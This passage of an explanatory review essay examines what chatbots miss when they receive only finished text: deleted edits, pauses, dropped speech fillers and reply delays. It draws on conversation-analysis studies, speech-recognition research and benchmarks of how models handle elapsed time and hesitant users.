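| "speak t", then "let me know when" | "you training tuesday?" | The start of a goodbye became a question |
| "becca and I are" | "two of us are" | Isla no longer volunteered herself and Becca to share a small room |
| A smiling face | A winking face | A friendly remark became a suggestive one |
| "knackerd" | "knackered!" | Spelling |

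The second row would have mattered most to the person at the other end, who was trying to settle which housemates would take the room. He never knew that he had two volunteers for a moment.

The reason for this division is practical. Listeners hear a speaker's changes of mind along with the slips, because a speaker can't take back a sound. A writer can remove a change of mind completely until they send the message, and has good reason to do so. However, the examples come largely from Isla's screen, so they don't show how often people in general rewrite messages this way.

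Meredith and Stokoe stress that people revise their words for much the same reasons when typing as when talking, and they call it premature to assume that online conversation works differently. This is persuasive as an account of writers, but the difference remains large for readers. A chatbot that receives only finished messages, like Joe, cannot see the revisions.

Writers can still choose to reveal a self-correction they made before sending. While arranging a film night, Isla types "bring", deletes it, and then writes that she "was gonna say bring one", but her friend doesn't own any films because he gets them illegally. She mentions the abandoned request to tease him. This was the only such case in Meredith's collection, and without the recording nobody could tell whether Isla had really started to make the request.

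### What pauses and deletions indicate about a writer

Meredith warns against treating deletions as direct evidence of what the writer was thinking, even when a recording captures them. Deletions show how a message changed, and sometimes what difference the change would have made to the reader, but we can only guess at the writer's motive.

Some guesses about why a writer edits or pauses are much safer than others. A writer who deletes "knackerd" and types "knackered" is almost certainly correcting the spelling. Replacing "becca and I" with "two of us" clearly changes what the writer is offering, but the motive could be tact, second thoughts or a wish to consult Becca first. A pause is weaker evidence than either edit because it contains no words. Another participant, Katie, pauses three times while typing "accomadation" and then remarks that this is not how to spell it. Without the remark,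 someone reading the key log might have concluded that she was having doubts about her offer of free accommodation.

*Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on designing chatbots with human-like typing, sorts hesitation and editing by whether they affect a character, a word, a sentence or a paragraph. This scheme is a design tool and does not provide evidence about causes.

Researchers have begun to log how people compose what they send to language models. *ExPerT* (2026), a project to adapt answers to the user's expertise, includes a typing record for the query "Explain the symmetry elements of molecules." On the word "Explain", the user pressed backspace seven times, and the average time between key presses was 4.1 seconds. The times varied so widely that one or more very long pauses must account for most of that average. On "the", the average was 0.13 seconds, with no deletions. Something evidently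 held the user up at the start, perhaps uncertainty about chemistry, the choice between "explain" and another instruction, or a message arriving on another screen.

Delays in such logs may come partly from the system rather than the user. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) recorded the chat messages and keystrokes of 65 students who revised essays with one of two AI tutors. It timed each turn from the previous logged event, so the measured times included the wait for the tutor's response, which was typically 18.3 seconds for one tutor and 4.1 seconds for the other. The researchers caution that their durations therefore partly reflect the speed of the system. A student using the slower tutor could appear to have thought for longer than a student using the faster one, even if both took the same time to think.

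Language models can also turn such records into confident prose. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), people wrote essays for 20 minutes while software saved timestamped versions of the text around each burst of deletion. A Gemini model then commented on their pauses and revisions. The researchers say its statements about what a writer intended or thought were interpretations, not measurements. An earlier system, described in *Can You See Me Think?* (2025), saved what a writer had typed before each use of the backspace key. Both methods preserve the abandoned wording, the most informative part of the record, but not the reason the writer abandoned it.

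### Speech that reaches the model as text

Audible hesitations can also be lost when a user speaks to a chatbot, because many voice products pass the sound through a speech recogniser and give the language model only the transcript.

Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that one recent speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, left out most "uhs" and "ums". It transcribed 6.6% of them in recordings of meetings and 22.9% in a test set made for word-for-word transcription, in which a single speaker reads conversational transcripts aloud.

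The recogniser had usually detected the missing fillers. It produces text piece by piece, choosing the highest-scoring candidate each time. Where the speaker had said "uh" or "um", the filler typically ranked second or third, behind the next word. The filler was mostly ahead of that word at an intermediate stage of the computation, but fell behind in later stages. Kim read those internal values and recovered enough fillers to raise the share transcribed in the meetings from 6.6% to 74%, with 14% more processing time.

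The same method failed for other kinds of hesitation. When a speaker broke off in the middle of a word, the recogniser had already selected a complete word, such as "probably". It also collapsed repetitions into a single word. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that even CrisperWhisper, a system built for verbatim transcripts, correctly transcribed 93% of fillers from 13 speakers, but only 73 to 78% of interrupted or repeated phrases and 30 to 56% of interrupted or repeated words. Restarts like Naomi's "could we-" are therefore harder to preserve than an "um", although they give the listener more information.

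According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), OpenAI's Whisper has no setting for keeping hesitations, and a suitable prompt makes fillers more likely to appear but often adds words that nobody said. Developers also have little incentive to make recognisers keep hesitations if their tests ignore them. *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of recorded interviews, has 1,432 fillers among 57,347 words and other tokens. In its comparison of nine recognition systems, the main measure counts errors only after fillers and cut-off words are removed from both the correct transcript and the system's output, so a recogniser that dropped every "um" would score no worse.

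Removing hesitations and self-corrections from a transcript can make a speaker sound more certain, though the cleaner text is usually better for someone reading the minutes of a meeting. Clark and Fox Tree begin their 2002 paper with a British academic answering a question about a colleague's plans. In the tidy version, he reports that a man named Mallet felt it would be a good thing if Oscar went. His actual words included a false start in which Mallet "said something about" it. The original sounds like someone trying to remember what Mallet had said, while the tidy version reads as a definite report of Mallet's opinion.

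## Does silence mean the same when people type, and when they type to a machine?

A slow reply still affects how people judge each other when they type, but typed conversation has no equivalent of the one-second silence that stands out in speech. What counts as slow depends on the medium and the person. People also have little reason to hint at something by staying silent with a chatbot that can't detect the silence. Their silence may still come from doubt, but it is probably a less reliable sign of doubt than the same silence between friends.

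### What a typed silence can contain

On the telephone, Ana hears Ben's answer as he speaks, but in chat she sees it only once he sends the whole message. Conversation analysts call chat "quasi-synchronous" because both people are there at the same time, but neither sees the other's message being written.

Ben therefore doesn't get the head start that keeps spoken gaps short. He has to read the question first. He can then try out an answer, look at his calendar or reply to somebody else, and Ana sees the same blank space throughout. They can also type at the same time, so the message that appears below a question may respond to something earlier. In that case, a program that measured the time between the two messages would record a prompt answer to a question that Ben had not yet answered.

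Many messaging apps restore some of the missing information. A read receipt shows Ana that Ben has opened her message, which rules out the most innocent reason for his silence, that he hasn't seen it. His silence is also harder to excuse once he knows she can see that he has read her question. A typing indicator, often a row of moving dots, lets Ana tell whether Ben is typing while she waits. But if the dots appear and then vanish, Ben may have decided not to send a refusal, or he may have gone to check a date. In Joe and Isla's Facebook chat, an indicator could have shown Joe that Isla had begun to write, but not what she deleted.

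### How people judge slow replies

Walther and Tidwell showed in 1995 that the timing of an email affects how people read it. They varied the time of day and compared replies sent within minutes with replies sent after 24 hours. According to Kalman and Rafaeli (2011), in *Online Pauses and Silence*, both time of day and reply speed changed how much liking or urgency a message seemed to express, and the effect depended on whether the message was about work or social life. According to the blog post *Frown and the Net Frowns With You*, a work email came across as more dominant when sent at night than by day, while a social email came across as less dominant at night.

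In text messages, delay is associated with refusal, as it is in speech. Across 329 texting exchanges, when someone took more than a minute to respond to a request or invitation, the response was much more likely to be a "no" than a "yes".

Kalman and Rafaeli tested much longer silences on 55 managers who were studying part-time for an MBA. Each read about Rafi, a 29-year-old applying to lead a sales team, who had made either a very good or a poor impression at his interview. They were asked to imagine that they had then emailed him to ask whether an earlier job had included any management. Rafi replied after a day or two weeks, or had still not replied after a month. Excluding undecided participants, 57% would recommend him if he replied within a day, and 19% if he had not replied after a month. The two-week delay had a similar effect, but just missed statistical significance.

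The silence surprised participants only when Rafi was a strong candidate. They rated how expected his behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and for the strong candidate the average fell from 5.4 for a reply within a day to 3.3 for no reply. For the weak candidate, the ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. Participants' overall evaluation of him followed the same pattern. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Sheldon, Thomas-Hunt and Proell, participants judged a delay more leniently when it came from a high-status partner.

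The fall from 57% to 19% probably overstates the effect of silence alone. Other participants read a reply from Rafi that praised the office, expressed hope of working there, and answered the question. Participants who read about a silent Rafi saw none of this, as Kalman and Rafaeli acknowledge. The two-week version tests delay more cleanly, and its effect on recommendations was less certain. Each version also had only about nine readers, who were imagining how they would react.

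Colleagues who depend on each other's emails often can't tell what a silence means. Kalman and Rafaeli cite a 2001 study by Cramton of 13 teams working across national borders. Interpreting silence was the most common problem and came up in every team. Some members could not tell whether the team had reached a decision.

### Why no fixed threshold carries over

In the telephone calls that Kendrick and Torreira studied, refusals outnumbered acceptances once the silence before a reply passed 700 ms. The one-minute mark in the text messages is more than eighty times as long. At an ordinary reading speed, a user needs nearly two seconds just to read "Shall I send the resignation letter now?", so every answer would be late by the telephone standard.

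The scale also varies between typed media. In *Pauses and Response Latencies*, Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006) measured reply delays in three collections: employee emails from the energy company Enron that US investigators had made public, university course forums, and Google Answers, a website where people paid for answers to their questions.

| Collection | Replies | Average delay | Sent within the average | Sent within ten times the average |
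|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 15,815 | 28.76 hours | 86% | 97% |
| University forums | 115,416 | 23.52 hours | 80% | 99% |
| Google Answers | 40,072 | 1.58 hours | 84% | 97% |

The averages differ by a factor of eighteen, but the distributions have much the same shape. Most replies come well before the average, and a few very late ones pull it up. Kalman and colleagues found a similar shape, on a different time scale, in published data on a 50-minute spoken conversation. The average pause was about 0.97 seconds, most pauses were shorter, and none lasted ten times the average.

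Kalman and colleagues propose defining online silence as no reply after ten times the average delay, which is about 12 days for the Enron emails and 16 hours for Google Answers. They add that after this point one can be more than 95% confident that no reply will come. This doesn't follow from their figures, because they counted only messages that got a reply. Suppose that 90 of every 100 messages eventually get one. About three of those replies come after the cut-off, and ten messages never get a reply, so roughly a fifth of the messages still unanswered at the cut-off will eventually get one. The rule is more reliable where many messages are never answered.

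The pattern also holds for individuals. Of the 74 Enron employees with more than 50 replies, 70 sent at least 70% of their replies within their own average delay. So it is reasonable to compare a person's delay with their own habits, as Ana would with Ben.

However, an average is a poor summary of those habits. If a user answers nine of a chatbot's questions in five seconds each and the tenth after an hour's lunch, their average delay is about six minutes, and the 45-second wait over the resignation letter looks quick. A better measure would be how many of the user's earlier replies to similar questions took longer than 45 seconds. Here only one did, so the wait is unusual for this user.

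Even an unusual delay may have nothing to do with reluctance. Kalman and colleagues quote late Enron replies from people who had been on holiday. They also quote a "reply" sent after 109 days that began "Hey Mom" and was unrelated to the original email. The writer had probably pressed reply to avoid typing the address. Stokoe, Huma and colleagues (2019) examined spoken responses that were delayed but still went along with what the other person wanted, in calls to mediators, police negotiators, emergency services and salespeople.

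People can also shape how quickly others expect them to reply. The University of Melbourne's *A very modern dilemma* describes people who always reply slowly so that nobody comes to expect a fast answer. For them, a slow reply is normal. Others deliberately withdraw from a conversation by waiting a little longer before each message, so that it loses momentum.

### Does a delay towards a chatbot communicate anything?

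In the 1950s the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the expressions that people *give* from those they *give off*. People give an expression when they use words or other recognised signs to convey something. They give off an expression when others draw conclusions from behaviour that seems to have some other purpose. If Ben says that Friday is a bit difficult, he gives Ana an excuse. If he takes a long time to say it, he may also give off reluctance. People can also stage the expressions they give off. The slow repliers in Melbourne's account do this when they want the other person to notice the slowness but not that it is planned.

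Whether a chatbot loses anything by missing a user's delay depends partly on what counts as communication. The philosopher Paul Grice held that when people mean something, they intend the listener to recognise that intention. A user who believes the software can't detect a pause can't intend it to recognise anything from one. By this standard, the 45 seconds before "ok yes" communicated nothing, and the model received everything the user meant to tell it.

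Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson took the opposite view in 1967, writing that "one cannot not communicate," a phrase Kalman and Rafaeli quote. On this view, silence is itself a message. Taken literally, that goes too far, since a user who leaves to answer the phone would be sending the chatbot a message. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a delay can be evidence of doubt even if the user meant it for nobody, just as a doctor can learn something from a limp that the patient isn't trying to show.

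The weaker claim is compatible with Grice's, because the user may have communicated nothing by waiting and the chatbot may still have missed useful evidence. The usefulness of that evidence in practice depends on how often people who hesitate before answering a machine are reluctant, and there are reasons to expect this rate to differ from the rate in conversation between people.

A user who regards a chatbot as a tool doesn't need the tact that may delay a spoken refusal, and can type "no". Doubt about the resignation itself should still slow them down, because they need time to think whoever is asking. Kalman and colleagues suggest that a person who receives an email addressed to them is obliged to reply as soon as is practical. Few people feel that obligation towards a chatbot, and a user can leave its question unanswered all afternoon without being rude. Delays in replying to a chatbot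 should therefore be due to tact less often, and to absence more often, than delays between people. But a short delay by someone who is clearly still at the keyboard could be fairly informative.

### How people treat a machine partner

This reasoning assumes that users treat chatbots as tools. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and it concerns what people say to machines rather than how long they take to say it.

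*Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) reports a study in which participants conversed with the chatbot Cleverbot. Some read its answers on a screen. Others sat opposite a person who heard Cleverbot's answers through a concealed earpiece and repeated them aloud. The researchers told some participants in advance that the words came from software and left the others to assume they were talking to a person.

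Participants were less likely to start repairs, such as asking what an odd answer meant, when they read the answers on a screen or knew that the answers came from software. (LSE's own summary, *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, contradicts the paper's abstract by saying that the presence of a person made no difference.) Participants made the most effort when they were face to face with a person and believed that the words were that person's own.

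In *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, the thesis that includes this experiment, Corti (2015) offers the explanation that to start a repair, a person needs to sense that the other party has attention that can be directed towards the problem. The same should apply to hinting by silence. Ben can hint by pausing after Ana's invitation because he knows that she is waiting and will wonder about the pause. A user who doesn't think of the chatbot as waiting can't hint this way.

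The experiment may exaggerate the effect for current systems. Cleverbot often gave strange answers, so people may have seen little point in questioning them. Current chatbots usually respond sensibly to a correction, which gives users more reason to make one. Abbaschian still argued in August 2026 that AI intermediaries make misunderstandings harder to catch, because a system that writes or alters messages can't notice its own misreading and has "no social reason to hesitate". But Abbaschian relies on Corti and Gillespie's experiment for evidence of how people treat artificial partners, so the argument adds no independent evidence on that point.

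Users of a language model can be polite to it. For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 conversations between GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and people who did not work or study in computing. In 13 of them (22%), the user checked whether the system could help before making the request. One asked "Do you know anything about knitting?" before asking about knitting techniques. Between people, such a question spares the other person from having to refuse. Users also thanked the system, and some told it "no worries" when it apologised.

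Okada interprets this as concern for the system's "face", the wish for approval and freedom from imposition that people protect in each other by being polite. Some of it has simpler explanations. Asking whether a program can do something is sensible if you don't know, and thanking may be a habit. The participants also chose which conversations to submit and knew that a researcher would read them, so some of their politeness may have been meant for her.

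Okada compared these conversations with 58 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users, many of them enthusiasts or researchers, compare the answers of two models. She found no preliminary questions there, and greetings in only two conversations. But the Arena conversations averaged 2.4 turns, against 10.4 in her own collection, which left less room for pleasantries. The contrast still suggests that users differ in how much they treat a chatbot as a social partner. Someone who forgives a program for its mistakes may well hesitate before turning down its suggestion, while someone who sends it bare instructions probably pauses for another reason.

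Okada's users also put some of their difficulties into words. They rephrased a request to get a better answer in 24% of her conversations, compared with 5% of the Chatbot Arena sample. One user wanted a word like "tittered" but more nervous, rephrased the request five times, and finished with "ah well. thank you". That user's disappointment is clear without timing data. A freelancer wanted a friendly email announcing a higher day rate and asked three times for a shorter or less formal version. The conversation stops after the last version. The freelancer may have been satisfied with it, or may have given up and written the email without help. Timestamps wouldn't show which, because the user would have stopped typing either way.

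## How much of the meaning survives in the words alone?

Words nearly always show which answer a person gave, and people listen mainly to the words to judge when a speaker is about to finish. Words are a poorer guide to how willing or sure someone is, especially when the whole message is one or two words long. Evidence about one of these matters is easily mistaken for evidence about another. In the resignation example, "ok yes" makes the answer clear and pressing send shows that the turn is over, but neither shows whether the user really wanted the letter sent.

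The amount of meaning lost when only text remains varies a great deal between the kinds of meaning researchers have measured. No published study appears to give one overall percentage.

### What a delay adds to a "yes" or a "no"

In the telephone calls that Kendrick and Torreira studied, 72 of the 195 responses were refusals (37%), so the odds of a refusal were 72 to 123, or 0.59. Bögels and colleagues give a rounded figure of about two thirds for refusals among responses delayed by 700 ms or more, which raises the odds to 2. For a listener who hears that much silence, the odds of a refusal are therefore about 3.4 times the overall odds.

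Information theory measures the same shift in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. For each possible answer, you take the logarithm (base 2) of its new probability divided by its old one, and weight the result by the new probability:

(2/3) × log₂(0.667 / 0.369) + (1/3) × log₂(0.333 / 0.631) ≈ 0.57 − 0.31 = 0.26 bits

A quarter of a bit is not much information. The silence changes a listener's best guess from "acceptance", which would have been right 63% of the time, to "refusal", which would be right 67% of the time, but it leaves the listener hardly more certain than before.

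The 0.26-bit figure is slightly too high. It is based on 18 refusals and 11 acceptances, so refusals made up 62% and the gain falls to 0.19 bits. On a stricter measure, which counts only complete silence and starts at 750 ms, refusals made up 69%. Only about 15% of responses were late. Averaged over all 195 responses, knowing whether an answer came after 700 ms gives about 0.03 bits of information, whereas hearing the answer gives 0.95.

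Once the listener hears or reads "no", the delay before it adds nothing about which answer the person gave. The delay is useful earlier, while the asker can still reword or withdraw the question. A chatbot that receives only finished messages can't do either before the answer arrives, so it loses nothing in this respect by missing the delay.

Occasionally the words alone don't settle whether a reply is an acceptance or a refusal. When Mark suggests that Joanne call him on Saturday morning, she replies that she'll probably call him on Thursday. Kendrick and Torreira counted this as a refusal because she proposed something else, but it could also be an eager acceptance. An assistant who classified a fifth of their cases again agreed with them 87% of the time. The delay before the reply might help a little with the cases where they disagreed.

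Nine of the 11 acceptances that came after 700 ms were qualified in some way, compared with 27 of the 112 that came sooner. By the same formula, a late start gives about 0.86 bits of information about whether an acceptance is qualified, more than three times as much as it gives about whether the answer is "yes" or "no". This is a rough estimate because there were only 11 late acceptances.

A reader can see most of these qualifications, because they consist of words such as "I think so" or "as far as I know". But Kendrick and Torreira also counted an acceptance as qualified if the speaker's voice was unusually quiet, low or flat. In one call, Margy wants Emma's help with some bookkeeping, and Emma offers to come after her soup and salad. Margy waits a full second, says "Well", pauses again, and says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma immediately asks whether it has to be done now. In text,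 Margy's reply would be "Well, okay", and only the "well" would make it seem a little grudging.

When someone says "sure" after a delay, no word in the text signals reluctance. Listeners in experiments by Roberts and colleagues judged speakers less willing when the answer came late, but those judgments don't show how willing such speakers actually are. The telephone calls don't show it either, because nobody asked the speakers how they felt.

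All these are figures for speech, and the same calculation for typed answers to a chatbot would need counts from chat.

### Clues that typing can keep

Many refusals start with a sound or word that warns of what is coming. Kendrick and Torreira give the share of responses with each opening that turned out to be refusals, from which one can work out the odds:

| What the listener notices | Chance of a refusal | Odds | Change in odds | Does it survive in typing? |
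|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 37% | 0.59 | | |
| A delay of 700 ms or more | About 67% | 2.0 | × 3.4 | No |
| "Well" | 78% | 3.5 | × 6.0 | Yes, if the writer types it |
| "Um" or "uhm" | 67% | 2.0 | × 3.4 | Seldom |
| An audible breath in | 60% | 1.5 | × 2.6 | No |
| None of these three openings | 21% | 0.27 | × 0.45 | |

The word "well" is a better warning of a refusal than silence, and it is easy to type. The rest of the answer usually contains other signs, since most speakers softened their refusals, often by giving a reason.

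A standard example in conversation analysis shows how much meaning can survive in the words alone. Rose invites Bea over for coffee that morning. Bea says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Her recorded answer also contains breaths, an "uhm" and a pause. Without them, the refusal would be just as clear, and Rose would still know that Bea appreciated the invitation and why she couldn't come.

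People may soften refusals less often when they type, especially to a machine. A plain "no" still gives the reader the answer, but less evidence about how the person feels.

### Finding the end of a turn

JP de Ruiter, a professor of psychology and computer science at Tufts University, said, "The pauses and other cues don't matter that much," but he was talking only about how people know when they can start speaking.

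In an experiment published in 2006 by de Ruiter, Holger Mitterer and Nick Enfield, people listened to recorded turns and tried to anticipate where each would end. They were accurate when the researchers flattened the pitch to a monotone but left the words intact, and less accurate when they could hear the intonation but couldn't make out the words. Tufts Now, the university's news site, quotes de Ruiter comparing the muffled speech to someone talking through a sock.

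Listeners predict how a sentence will continue, so they can tell in advance where it might be complete. If someone says "Do you want to come to dinner on Friday?", a listener can tell from the grammar alone that the end of "Friday" is a good point to start answering. Hearing the voice still helps in difficult cases such as interruptions and misunderstandings.

De Ruiter's remark therefore concerns whether a listener needs pauses to find the end of a speaker's turn, not what the silence after a question suggests about the person who has to answer. Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) discuss that silence separately in *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, where they write that longer delays before a response often signal reluctance, citing Kendrick and Torreira's telephone study.

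If the words are enough for people, language models might also do well at this task. Umair and colleagues tested that on 55 turns from unscripted conversations between students. They played the turns to 118 people, about 59 per turn, and asked them to say something like "hmm" or "yes" wherever a response seemed possible. A point counted as an opportunity to speak if more than 30% responded there. The researchers then gave the models the same turns one word at a time and had them classify whether each word was followed by such a point.

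The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, found about 15% of the points, and only about 15% of the points it chose were right. The comparison is a little unfair because the people heard the voices while the models had only the words, but the monotone experiment suggests that people would have managed well without intonation.

*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) reanalyses the same recordings and shows that the words contain much more of this information than models' answers to direct prompts show. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed points, marking every word would score about 0.19, and the best of six openly available models scored 0.22. Showing the models the words that came next did not reliably help, and training one of them on the task raised the best score only to 0.27.

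Umair and de Ruiter then had a model write 25 possible continuations after each word, rather than give a verdict, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. After "I left my keys at the", most continuations would name a place, but after "office" they could be about almost anything. The researchers treated a sudden rise or fall in this variation as a possible place to respond. This method scored 0.545 on average across 2,304 combinations of settings, and two continuations per word worked about as well as 25. Measures based only on how predictable the next words were scored about 0.33.

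These experiments show that a model can fail to report something that is present in the text. A model could likewise overlook signs of hesitation that a human reader would notice, such as a "well" or a half-hearted "I suppose". The experiments used models from 2024 and a small set of English recordings, so they don't show how well current models would do.

Detecting the end of a turn is a minor problem in typed chat, because the software treats the turn as finished when the user presses send. This goes wrong mainly when someone spreads one thought over several messages and the chatbot answers the first.

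### How far text predicts the voice

*Prosody* is the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech, including its pauses. A plain transcript leaves it out, but some of it repeats what the words already show. If a reader could work out from the text exactly how a sentence would sound, removing the sound would lose nothing.

Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, measured this overlap in 585 hours of English audiobooks read by 2,456 people. They matched each word to the recording and noted how loud and long it was, how its pitch moved, how much it stood out, and how long a pause followed. Then they trained language models to predict each of these values from the text. The overlap is the amount by which the text reduces uncertainty about the value, given here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

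| Feature of the spoken word | Uncertainty removed by the full text |
|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.30 nats |
| Standing out from the three words before | 0.48 nats |
| Length of the pause afterwards | 0.62 nats |
| Standing out overall | 0.70 nats |
| Duration per syllable | 0.74 nats |

Text predicts loudness worst. If the values followed a bell curve, 0.30 nats would mean that the text narrows the range of likely loudness by about a quarter, and 0.74 nats would mean that it narrows the range of likely durations by about half. Pitch can't be compared on this scale because Wolf and colleagues described each pitch movement with eight numbers instead of one.

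These figures can't be converted into a percentage of prosody that text preserves, because the uncertainty of a continuous quantity such as loudness has no fixed total to divide by. This uncertainty can even be negative, as it is for pauses in this study.

We can also learn little about reluctance from the result for pauses. There was no pause after 89.4% of the words. The pauses that a model can predict are largely those at the ends of phrases and sentences, and the model could see the punctuation. A pause that would reveal doubt is one we would have no reason to expect from the text. The recordings also contain no gaps before a reply, because people reading a book aloud aren't answering a question or at risk of disappointing anyone.

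Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, used the same collection of audiobooks but removed the punctuation and varied how many neighbouring words the model was given. Predictions of pitch, loudness and emphasis kept improving until the model had roughly three to eight preceding words. Predictions of pauses did not improve beyond two preceding words, though they describe their pause results as noisy. They also suspect that audiobooks exaggerate the overlap between words and prosody, because authors write books to be understood without a voice.

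This suggests that how someone would say a reply is hardest to infer from its words when the reply is short. If the whole reply is "Okay", it contains no earlier words to use as clues. The question before it may help, but neither study tested conversations.

### What a recording adds to a transcript

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly for a few kinds of meaning. They trained one set of models to judge single sentences from a transcript and another to judge them from the recording, then calculated how much more information the recording provided. It added 0.20 bits about whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic, 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions a podcast speaker expressed, and 0.38 bits about whether a sentence was a question.

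Half of the comedy lines were sarcastic, so telling for certain whether a line was sarcastic would take one bit of information. The recording provided 0.22 bits and the transcript only about 0.02, because the same words, such as "I really love this place!", can be sincere or sarcastic. Even with the recording, most of the models' uncertainty remained.

These figures probably overstate what a current chatbot loses. The text models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and processed one sentence at a time, although Yadavalli and colleagues note that earlier lines help in detecting sarcasm. The researchers also removed question marks from the transcripts, but people who type usually include them. Writers can also use emojis and italics to convey some of what a voice would.

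None of the three measurements concerns willingness or doubt. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) comes closest. Its review of earlier research lists slower responses, more pauses and slower speech as typical of doubtful speakers. The paper describes hedges in the text, such as "maybe", as complementary evidence, so a speaker may show doubt in one of these ways and not the other.

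### Where the loss is greatest

*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) compares conversations in which a user states a reservation with ones in which only the user's manner reveals it. In each of its 480 scenarios, a simulated user looks for something such as a cheap flight and has three further wishes that they don't mention at first. The assistant can ask questions and make recommendations, and it succeeds if the conversation ends with the best of 11 options. In one version, the user responds to an imperfect flight with "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work", in a hesitant voice.

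Five text-only models, including Claude Opus 4.6, took part in both versions. In some runs, the researchers also gave them a correct label at each turn showing whether the user still had a reservation:

| | Words only | Words and correct label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states the reservation | 66.4% | 72.7% | 6.3 points |
| User only sounds hesitant | 26.9% | 63.7% | 36.8 points |

The hesitation label helped almost six times as much when the user's words left out the reservation. But users who stated the reservation, with no label, still got slightly better results than users who left it unstated and had their hesitation labeled perfectly. Stating a reservation can show what is wrong as well as that something is wrong.

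Part of the 36.8 points did not come from detecting hesitation. In a smaller test with 48 scenarios, the models succeeded 34.8% of the time without labels and 68.1% with correct ones. When Liu and colleagues told the models at every turn that the user had a reservation, whether or not it was true, they succeeded 53.3% of the time. More than half of the gain in this test therefore came from discouraging the models from settling too early. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they always revealed a wish when the assistant asked about it. A real user who pauses may have no unspoken wish, or may not want to discuss it.

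Missing hesitation is most likely to matter in short answers to requests for consent. A refusal tends to come with an explanation, but an acceptance needs only one word, and a person with doubts can type it as easily as a person without them. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, Anne is going to help Nina prepare for a job interview and suggests meeting on Monday. After half a second, Nina says "Okay" very quietly. Anne tells her to come over in the morning. After another half second, Nina says "Okay" again, then mentions that she has a lunch that day. They settle on one o'clock.

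Nina's quiet voice may have been an early sign of the problem, but Anne didn't treat it as one. In text, both replies would look like ordinary agreement. A person reading them would probably learn about the lunch a moment later and change the plan. By then, an assistant with calendar access could have booked the morning and told other people. If it had sent a resignation letter instead, the correction might come too late.

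Terse writers are probably the hardest to interpret, though none of these studies tested them separately. When someone who usually writes full, friendly sentences replies "ok", the change of style is a clue that survives in the text. But if someone replies "ok" to everything, their enthusiastic and reluctant answers look identical, and any difference would show only in how long they took to answer or what they do next.

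## Do models answer better when they are given timing or keystroke data?

Message times help models somewhat with questions that depend on elapsed time, such as whether a price or a medical instruction still applies, but models often ignore the times unless the software also states what they imply. The evidence for keystroke data is thinner. In an experiment with 40 students, it reduced the error in guessing a user's expertise by about 18%, though part of that reduction may come from a difference in the instructions. These experiments concern schedules, expertise and programming, so they don't show whether timing could reveal a reluctant "yes".

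### Deciding whether old information still holds

An agent that looked up a train delay an hour ago should check again before answering a new question about the delay, but it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth twice. To test whether models make this choice as people do, Cheng and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, ranging from baggage rules that rarely change to share prices that change within seconds. GPT-4o produced conversations for them, and 1,864 passed the researchers' checks.

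Each conversation had three versions that differed only in the time before the user's last question. This time averaged three seconds, three minutes or three hours in the fastest-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days or three months in the slowest. At least five people judged whether the agent should use its tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers dropped 46% of the 5,592 versions because the judgements were too uncertain or divided, so the models were tested only on cases where people largely agreed.

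The score averages how often a model used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always used the tool would score 50%, the same as random guessing. Without message times, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen models improved, but none scored above 65%.

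Timestamps made most models use tools more in both kinds of case, including those where people thought it unnecessary. The models also used tools more in conversations with more turns, even when elapsed times were similar. Cheng and colleagues suspect that models treat the number of turns as a sign that information has gone stale.

Most models did no better when told the elapsed time outright, for example "2 minutes passed", than when given timestamps, and a few improved by at most 1 to 4%. Difficulty with subtraction therefore doesn't explain the low scores. In the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, timestamps appeared less than 4% of the time. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect.

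Two remedies worked better. Detailed rules with examples substantially improved two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training small open-weight models on people's choices produced large gains, even in scenarios left out of the training. So models can learn how long is too long for a given kind of information, but the ones tested mostly hadn't.

### Rules that expire during a conversation

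Newer models still have the problem, though it is much smaller in the best one. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests 13 models on everyday rules with a time limit. In one scenario, a user is having a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has already told them not to drink anything, even water, in the two hours before. At 10:05 they ask whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The right answer is not to drink it, because the limit passed 35 minutes earlier, but Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

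The main set has 3,418 such inputs, built from 128 templates. Some ask directly how much time has passed. Others make an ordinary request that breaks the rule, or one that looks similar but is allowed. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Elapsed time correct | Broken rules caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
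| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
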